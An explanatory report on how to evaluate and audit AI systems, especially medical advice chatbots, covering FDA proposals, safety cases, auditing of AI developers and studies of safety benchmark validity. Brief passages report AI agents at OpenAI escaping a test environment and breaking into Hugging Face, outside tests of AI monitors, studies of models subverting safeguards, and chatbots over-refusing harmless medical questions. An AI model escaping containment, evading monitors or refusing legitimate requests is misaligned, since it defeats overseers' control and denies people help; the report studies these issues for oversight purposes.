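| Clinician adjudication | Doctors judge its answers in real cases | What patients do with the advice |
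| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients who use it | Rare failures, unless the study is very large |

For a chatbot, the third level may be more informative than its position suggests, because its actors can respond to what the chatbot says. The first two levels fairly test only the chatbot's first reply. Testing with actual patients also matters, since people using chatbots in a randomized study did far worse than the chatbots did alone.

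The FDA doesn't think every device would need a prospective study. It has also left open how good the device has to be. According to WSGR, the device could be compared with a panel of clinicians, doctors in ordinary practice, or the care patients would get without it. The last comparison is the most relevant for a patient who would otherwise wait three days for an appointment, but it would let a mediocre chatbot pass wherever care is poor.

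Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, regards the framework's benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially new names for verification and validation, which manufacturers already carry out. She thinks the difficult parts are choosing sample sizes and deciding what a device with variable outputs should be required to do. The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes but doesn't discuss how manufacturers should write those requirements.

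#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring might include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. Repeating the benchmarks would be particularly useful when the supplier of the underlying model changes it, because this can alter the device without any decision by the manufacturer.

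Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of the device and one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells help with this kind of testing, but its argument is sound for common faults. If 5% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, clinicians who read 200 random replies a week will see about ten unsafe ones in the first week.

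Rare faults take longer to find. Suppose the chatbot sends 7,000 replies a week and one in 10,000 is lethal. The same reviewers would need 50 weeks on average to find the first lethal reply, and by then patients would have received about 35. Reviewing more of the emergencies would shorten the delay, but some patients would still be harmed before reviewers found the fault. The trade makes most sense where a nurse checks each reply or where errors are easy to reverse.

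Lenz notes that the FDA previously offered to accept later evidence, in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. MedTech Dive reports that companies in a current pilot, the TEMPO programme, can collect real-world data without first obtaining authorization, and that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

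### What the paper changes, and how people responded

The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, doesn't communicate what evidence the agency expects, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Covington thinks formal policy could still be months or years away.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, which were due by 19 October 2026, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The advice in them varied widely. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects to testing for general "competency", which it thinks could imply that software has human-like ability. It wants devices tested on specific tasks under the conditions of their intended use. It also asks for objective rules, with worked examples, for placing devices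 on the grid, since manufacturers might otherwise describe similar products differently. The Chamber represents manufacturers among others, but such rules would also help buyers compare products.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors were more concerned about who would be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that these groups want technology companies to answer for the devices' safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That is true of the technical work, but Epic was also well equipped, and researchers at Michigan still had to find out how its sepsis model performed on Michigan's patients. A manufacturer could pay for local tests and supply the tools, but it would still need each hospital's data and staff.

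Sources conflict on whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device. The government's spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that it had not. Innolitics, however, reports that on 23 December 2025 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to an UpDoc product that contains a large language model. The firm describes a design in which the model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol governs the medical decisions, under a clinician's supervision. Both statements could be true if the government counts only devices whose medical decisions come from generative AI, but the spokesperson didn't give a definition. Neither account suggests that the FDA has authorized a chatbot to make such decisions on its own.

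### A model with no single intended use

Device review is a good guide for evaluating the hospital's advice line, which has known users and a specific purpose. It is less helpful for the general-purpose model underneath. Reviewers of a 510(k) submission must decide whether two products have the same intended use, and that question has no clear answer for a model that both writes poems and discusses chest pain. The FDA avoids the question by reviewing the finished device.

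Hall Render suggests that a developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential master file with the model's known failures, health benchmark results and arrangements for updates. Each manufacturer that used the model could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Hall Render stresses that the file would not clear the model for any medical use, and that each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe. This is sensible, because several manufacturers could rely on one set of standardized results and add their own evidence for each use. But hospitals couldn't read the file, and a developer may see little reason to submit one.

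Even a specialized chatbot can move outside its intended use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a conversation that starts with general information and gradually turns into instructions. The chatbot may also change after review, such as when a hospital adds its own instructions.

The biggest gap is products that claim no medical purpose. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's oversight, although many people ask them about their health. A company may therefore face a full review for a careful tool that covers one disease, but none for a chatbot that will discuss every disease. Intended use also does little against deliberate misuse, because no developer lists making weapons among its product's purposes.

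A developer could still borrow the method by treating its model's most dangerous foreseeable uses as intended uses and collecting separate evidence for each. It would have to rely on broader tests and on monitoring how people use the model to cover uses it can't foresee.

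## Auditing: a common procedure with tests chosen case by case

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so nobody can write a complete list of tests for it. Financial auditors have a similar problem. A bank, a supermarket chain and a software company that overstated their profits would do it in different parts of their accounts, so no single set of checks would catch all three. Accountants therefore standardize the claim a company makes, how sure the auditor has to be and the form of the final report, but leave the choice of tests to the auditor. Several groups proposed in 2026 that outsiders examine AI developers in much the same way.

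### How a financial audit works

A company's managers publish its accounts and state that these follow a shared set of rules, such as International Financial Reporting Standards. The auditor then looks for material misstatements, which are errors or omissions large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

Auditors often set the threshold for a material error at about 5% of profit before tax, which is $1 million for a supermarket chain and a software company that each report $20 million. They then work out where an error of that size is most likely. The supermarket may be counting spoiled or stolen goods as stock, so its auditor visits the warehouses and counts the goods. The software company may have recorded all the income from three-year contracts in the first year, so its auditor reads the contracts. Counting stock at both companies would be more uniform, but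 it would reveal almost nothing about the software company.

The amount of testing also varies, because auditors aim for roughly the same overall risk at every client:

risk of missing a material error = chance that the accounts contain one × chance that the tests miss it

Suppose the auditor accepts a risk of 5%. If good internal controls keep the chance of a material error at the supermarket to 10%, tests that miss half of such errors are enough. If the chance at the software company is 50%, its tests can miss only one in ten. The auditor can check $40 million of recorded sales by picking individual dollars at random and examining the sale each belongs to. This would require 28 clean results at the supermarket and 91 at the software company. Auditors rarely know these chances, and many use grades such as "low" and "high" instead, so in practice they use the formula mainly to decide where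 to test more.

The audit ends with an opinion in standard wording. The auditor gives a clean opinion if the accounts are fair in all material respects, a qualified one if there is a specific problem, and an adverse one if the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

A full audit provides reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. For half-year accounts, companies often pay for a review instead, in which the auditor mainly asks questions and looks for unusual figures. A review provides only limited assurance. The auditor concludes that nothing suggested the accounts were wrong, which is weaker than concluding that they are right.

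### Why accountants rank comparability second

The International Accounting Standards Board's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) names two fundamental qualities of useful financial information, relevance and faithful representation. Information is relevant if it could make a difference to a decision, and faithful if it is as complete, neutral and free from error as possible. Comparability, verifiability, timeliness and understandability form a second group of qualities that make information more useful. The Board puts comparability in this group because it cannot make an irrelevant or misleading figure useful, while a relevant and faithful figure can be useful even if no other company publishes one like it.

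The Board also distinguishes comparability from uniformity. Suppose two delivery firms each spend $10 million on trucks. One firm's trucks last five years and the other's last ten, so the true annual costs are $2 million and $1 million. If a uniform rule required both firms to spread the cost over ten years, both would report $1 million a year, which would hide the difference. Similarly, using identical public benchmark questions for the hospital's two chatbots hid how badly A handled vague messages.

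Companies can abuse the freedom to judge how long their trucks will last. Waste Management, an American rubbish-collection company, inflated its profits in the 1990s partly by overstating how long its trucks would last and what they would be worth at the end. In 1998 it corrected its past profits by $1.7 billion. The Board accepts that allowing several methods for the same thing makes accounts less comparable, and accounting standards limit the choice. Accountants can rank comparability second partly because they already have a lot of it. They share detailed rules and state nearly all their figures in money, while AI evaluators have no equivalent of either.

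### A safety case for the hospital

In AI, the nearest thing to a set of accounts is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators have long required safety cases from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, which puts the burden of proof on the operator.

Suppose the hospital wants to use chatbot B on its advice line, with a nurse who reads every reply before it goes out. The hospital's main claim is that no more than 2% of the replies patients receive will be unsafe. It makes a separate claim about emergencies, since an average could hide poor results there. The test results below are invented, and the limits are at 95% confidence.

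| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 15% of B's draft replies are unsafe | Clinicians found 69 unsafe drafts in replies to 600 typical messages (11.5%, upper limit 14%) | Patients start to ask about other things |
| Nurses stop at least 90% of unsafe drafts | Nurses stopped 190 of 200 unsafe drafts hidden among safe ones (95%, lower limit 91%) | Nurses paid more attention during the test |
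| The system alerts a nurse at once in at least 99% of emergencies | It missed none of 300 test emergencies (upper limit for misses 1%) | A patient describes a heart attack as indigestion |
| The product in use is the one that the hospital tested | The contract forbids unannounced changes, and the hospital logs each version | The supplier changes the underlying model without telling anyone |

If the first two claims are true, at most 15% × 10%, or 1.5%, of replies will be unsafe when they reach patients. The argument is weakest at the nurses' check. If tired nurses stop only 80% of unsafe drafts, the figure rises to 3% and the main claim fails, although B's own results haven't changed. A good reviewer would therefore ask to repeat the nurses' test at the end of a night shift, but would examine something else at a hospital where no nurse checks the drafts.

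### Proposals for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach for the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would also compare its practices with relevant standards. Every audit would follow the same steps and apply criteria set in advance, and every report would give the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. But the auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the inquiry if they found something worrying.

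The proposal covers the whole company because a sound result for one product can mislead people about the rest. A developer may control its public chatbot well while its staff use an internal version with far wider permissions. It may also relax a filter soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues would limit each conclusion to the version and settings that the auditors examined, and would have it withdrawn if those changed materially.

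They propose four levels of assurance.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying several versions of a model | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Secret projects and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
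| 3. High | Several years, with full access to the models and any part of the company | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels describe how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and they described their cost estimates as very uncertain. Their sample conclusion for level 1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. This resembles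 the wording of a financial review and deserves about as much weight.

The proposers acknowledge that the plan has a large gap, because there are no generally accepted criteria for these audits that are detailed enough to use. They also want auditors to be free to decide what counts as success or failure in a test. Financial auditors have some of this freedom when they set materiality, but the accounts they audit follow shared rules. If AI auditors chose both the tests and the pass marks, their reports might follow the same layout but have little else in common.

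Actual examinations have been much smaller. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two in which outsiders worked inside a developer with employee-like access. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

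A longer one is now planned. In November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. The subject is narrow, but four months is enough time to follow up a surprising result.

### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

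The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and systems built for a particular use. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate them, and can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers can meet these standards of evidence with many different tests.

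Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) recommended all three qualities in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, before the Code existed. They define internal validity as the extent to which results are true in the test setting and do not come from flaws in the method. An evaluation is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Their fourth recommendation was portability, meaning that different organizations can easily run the same evaluation. Portability isn't among the three qualities in Appendix 3, although it would probably do the most to make developers' results comparable.

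The Code also requires developers to use qualified, independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. It calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires an assessment based on the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance to suit that purpose. A European hospital's advice line could well count as high-risk, either as a medical device or as a system for triaging emergency patients.

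The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed to delay the high-risk rules for the uses listed in the Act from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU therefore has rules in force for evaluating the model underneath the advice line, but not yet for assessing the advice line as a high-risk system.

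California leaves more to the developer. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing such risks, but they choose the warning thresholds, tests and safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

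Illinois also requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance with the law each year. The audit should expose a company that ignores its own plan, but it may do little about one that follows a weak plan, because the law doesn't specify which tests to run or what results to require.

### Comparing one sound case with another

Critics can object that two good arguments about two systems may not be comparable. For example, a second hospital with no nurse to spare might restrict its chatbot to questions about common medicines and show that no more than 2% of the replies are unsafe. An auditor could accept both hospitals' arguments. Patients would then know that both services meet the same limit, but not which is safer.

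A regulator deciding only whether each hospital may open its service doesn't need to know which is safer. A buyer choosing between two products does, and so also needs a common test. But the regulator still can't judge the hospitals consistently if the second one counts a reply as unsafe only when somebody ends up in intensive care. The definition of harm, the acceptable limit and the required level of confidence therefore have to be the same for both hospitals, even if their tests differ.

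### When judgement hides weak evidence

Safety cases have failed badly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. A careful safety case would have identified the fault that caused the fire. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to document its safety and did not search hard for reasons it might be unsafe.

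AI audits could repeat this mistake, and the claims they start from are often vaguer. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Otherwise, an evaluator could investigate a company and report only an overall judgement, and nobody else could tell whether the investigation was any good.

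Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead builds the whole assessment around confirming or disproving developers' safety claims. This can work if the claims are specific. An evaluator can't test a claim like "Our monitoring is adequate." But if a developer claims that its monitors catch at least 80% of planted sabotage attempts within an hour, an evaluator can plant some and count how many are caught in time. The kind of investigation Cotra wants would help developers and regulators learn which specific claims matter, so there's a good case for doing it first.

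More access alone doesn't solve this problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point in its title, and the Hugging Face investigation illustrates it. The evaluators worked inside OpenAI's offices, but according to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A reader told only that independent experts had spent six days on site would overestimate how much they could establish. An auditor's report should contain enough detail for people outside the company to compare the evaluators' measurements with their conclusions.

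### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Waste Management's auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew about many of the company's errors and proposed corrections. The managers refused to make them, and Andersen gave the accounts clean opinions anyway. Between 1991 and 1997, Andersen billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other work. More testing would not have helped, because the auditor already had the evidence.

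Andersen also audited Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 exposed a huge accounting fraud. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audits of public companies. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the Board still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The Board chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower, but these failures occurred in a mature profession with detailed standards.

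An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more radical change. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these plants also cut their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

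AI auditing still resembles the old system in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected, and proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

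The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks for evaluators who have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator could still go easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues also want to find ways to stop auditors from depending financially on the companies they audit.

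A central fund could pay AI auditors, as one paid the auditors in Gujarat. Repeating the AI auditors' measurements would be harder than taking a second reading at a factory chimney, which anyone with the right equipment can do. Only someone with the same access to a developer's systems could repeat an audit of its internal models, so whoever oversees the auditors would need that access too.

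## Whether identical tests give comparable scores

The main reason to give every AI model the same test is to make their scores comparable. Uniform testing can fail to do this in two ways. Another equally uniform test of the same property may rank the models differently, or a single test may favour some models even though all of them face identical conditions. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first kind of failure.

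### Five benchmarks taken apart

The most direct evidence comes from *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which studied five benchmarks that send harmful requests to a model and check whether it complies. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, made up of a judge model, its instructions and a rule for what counts as unsafe. All five take their harm categories from major AI companies' usage policies, so a buyer might expect them to be interchangeable.

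Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined the prompts from each of five benchmarks with all five scorers. This gave 25 combinations, five of which were the published benchmarks. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all the scorers marked the same answers. Four of the models were ordinary chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. Three were "abliterated", or altered to remove their tendency to refuse. The other six were popular fine-tuned versions, some of them for finance or medicine.

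The scorers disagreed enormously about the replies to one set of prompts, from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Share of the same replies marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A reply that doesn't refuse and is specific and convincing | About 45% |
| HarmEval | A reply that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
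| HEx-PHI | A score of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | A reply with specific harmful details | About 12% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their rankings because it marks nearly everything unsafe and so can hardly distinguish one model from another. A scorer that was only stricter than the others might still rank the models in the same order.

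A model's unsafe rate varied more when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same (9.9 points). But the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive. Both figures are much larger than the three-point gap between the hospital's two chatbots.

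The JailbreakBench scorer's scores varied least across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with 14.2 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict rule. That may be right, but a scorer that marks few replies unsafe also has less room to vary. Their finding about prompts is more useful to test designers. Scorers agreed most on prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose makers chose requests with specific answers, and least on prompts from HarmEval, whose makers selected them partly for toxic wording.

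### Stable at the ends, unstable in the middle

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then ranked the 13 models under each of the remaining combinations. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe, so a buyer could have identified those two as a concern using any of these tests.

The order in the middle of the ranking depended much more on the test. The three least stable models had all received extra training for a particular field. One finance model ranged over nine of the 13 positions, and Meditron3, a medical model, ranged over six. A hospital is likely to choose among models of this kind, and a different benchmark could give it a different winner.

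Each of these tests used the same prompts and the same scorer for all 13 models. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its model had beaten a rival's under identical conditions, and the rival could say the same about a different test. Each result supports a claim only about that test's prompts and its definition of unsafe. To claim more broadly that one model is safer, a developer would need agreement between the tests or a good reason to prefer one of them.

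### What the multitrait-multimethod test found

Benchmarks that agree overall may still disagree about a particular harm. To check this, Khan and Hadfield-Menell used multitrait-multimethod analysis, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Suppose teachers and parents both rate children for shyness and diligence. The teachers' shyness ratings should match the parents' shyness ratings better than they match the teachers' own diligence ratings. If they don't, the teachers' ratings may reflect how teachers see children more than how shy the children are.

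Here the traits are categories of harm and the methods are benchmarks. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated two averages:

- The convergent correlation shows how closely different benchmarks agree on the ranking of models for the same harm.
- The discriminant correlation shows how closely the ranking for that harm matches the rankings for other harms within the same benchmark.

Both use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher than its discriminant correlation.

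| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
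| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

The passes and failures in the first seven rows mean little, because with 13 models a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94, and none of these rows has a gap larger than 0.03. The useful finding is that the benchmarks agreed fairly well on most of the concrete harms and poorly on the last three categories. A hospital worried about patients' privacy should be especially wary of a score from one benchmark.

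Some of the prompts that scorers disagreed on most asked how people use surveillance cameras or data breaches to obtain private information. One scorer might penalize any substantial explanation, while another might object only to usable instructions. On prompts about race and politics, models often refused and explained why, but some scorers marked even those replies as unsafe.

The sample limits how far these results extend. The models are small by current standards, and several are variants of the same parent, so they provide less independent evidence than 13 unrelated models would. Including abliterated models probably raised many of the correlations, because a model that never refuses will score badly in almost every harm category. The categories matched only by name, so two benchmarks' "privacy" prompts may have covered different things. Each scorer combined a judge model, instructions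 and a threshold, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the differences.

### The same label on different tests

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to a much larger sample. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared the rankings. They left eight benchmarks out of their main analysis, four because they barely separated the models and four because of problems with answer formats.

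Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge generally ranked models similarly, even when they measured different concepts, but safety benchmarks often disagreed. Two benchmarks for refusal, or two for bias, sometimes gave unrelated or even reversed rankings. Desai and colleagues looked at bias more closely and found that a benchmark's gender rankings matched its own race rankings better than they matched another benchmark's gender rankings. In one analysis, whether two benchmarks both used a judge model predicted their similarity better than whether they measured the same concept.

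BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, may belong with reasoning benchmarks instead. It asks models questions about short passages. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

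Because a concept can have several parts that vary independently, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Their example is the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, that need not rise and fall together. This is a fair defence of a benchmark that measures one part of safety well, but it doesn't help a buyer compare "bias: 92%" for one model with "bias: 88%" for another when the figures come from different benchmarks.

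Desirable scores do not always rise together. Models that refused harmful requests more often tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A hospital would want to see both results, since an average could hide a chatbot's refusal to discuss overdoses with worried parents.

Scores can be hard to compare because benchmarks often lack an agreed definition of what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were particularly common in alignment benchmarks, which often test for qualities such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed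 to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers could not tell whether a small lead was luck. These percentages cover benchmarks of all kinds, not just safety benchmarks, and they are approximate because pairs of experts who checked the same papers agreed only moderately.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Two models can also differ on a safety test because one is generally more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened among the models of the time. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability and combined the results into the single weighted score that captured the most variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between this score and the results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

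| Benchmark | Supposed subject | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68. TruthfulQA was therefore as closely related to general ability as an ordinary ability test. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. They also warn that a low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test with random scores would also have a low correlation.

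A measure of calibration can work for one comparison and mislead in another. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

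| Model | Answers correct | Stated confidence | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | Always 90% | Perfect | 0.09 |
| Y | 60% | Always 60% | Perfect | 0.24 |
| Z | 90% | Always 100% | Overconfident | 0.10 |

The Brier score rightly ranks X above Z, which answers just as many questions correctly but is overconfident. But it also ranks Z far above Y, whose confidence matches its accuracy exactly. In Ren and colleagues' data, rankings by Brier score were almost the same as rankings by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. A measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy.

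Whether a safety score's correlation with general ability is a flaw depends on who is using the score. A hospital benefits if a more capable chatbot gives fewer wrong doses, whatever the reason. But a funder who wants to know whether safety research is working needs to separate the effect of the research from the effect of greater ability, because a larger model might have scored higher without the research.

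### When equal conditions are unfair

So far the problem has been disagreement between uniform tests. A single uniform test can also be unfair to some of those who take it. Testing specialists call a test invariant if people with the same level of the construct have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. If *X* is the score, *θ* the level of the construct and *g* the group, then:

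P(*X* | *θ*, *g*) = P(*X* | *θ*)

A mathematics problem about snow on a roof is biased if a pupil in Florida is less likely to solve it than an equally skilled pupil in Colorado. Test makers can look for such items by comparing pupils from the two states who have the same total score. This method can miss biased items if most of the test favours Colorado, because the total score will then be biased as well.

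For AI, the equivalent rule is that two equally safe models should have the same chance of each score. Some evidence suggests that judge models break this rule. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Two equally safe chatbots could therefore get different scores from the same judge because only one of them apologizes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that judges overstated the success of attacks three- or fourfold, depending on the model under attack.

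One way to judge a school test accommodation, such as a Braille paper or extra time, is to see which pupils it helps. If extra time helps pupils with dyslexia and makes no difference to others, it has removed an obstacle unrelated to the subject. If it helps everyone equally, the test was partly measuring speed, and allowing only some pupils extra time gives them an unfair advantage. The evidence on extra time falls between these two cases. A 2005 review by the testing specialist Stephen Sireci and colleagues found that it tended to help all pupils but helped those with disabilities more.

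In a 2020 article, *Standardization and UNDERSTANDardization in Educational Assessment*, Sireci argued that rigid uniformity can make scores less comparable, because the same conditions can hinder one person but not another. He wanted test makers to learn more about the people they test and to allow them enough flexibility to show what they know.

An AI evaluator could borrow the check used for test accommodations. If rewording the instructions helps one model and leaves the others unchanged, the original wording was probably an obstacle for that model. Deciding whether to remove the obstacle is harder in AI evaluation. Blindness has nothing to do with skill at mathematics, but a chatbot that copes badly with unclear wording may be dangerous on an advice line where most messages are vague.

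### The same prompts or the best prompts

Choosing between identical conditions and the best conditions for each model can change which one wins. Suppose the hospital's two chatbots had these rates of safe replies on the public benchmark:

| | No added instructions | Instructions that suit each chatbot best |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 94% | 95% |
| Chatbot B | 91% | 96% |

A is better for someone who will use the chatbot without instructions. The hospital will write its own instructions and can adapt them to whichever product it buys, so the second column is more relevant to its decision, although neither column is based on its patients' messages.

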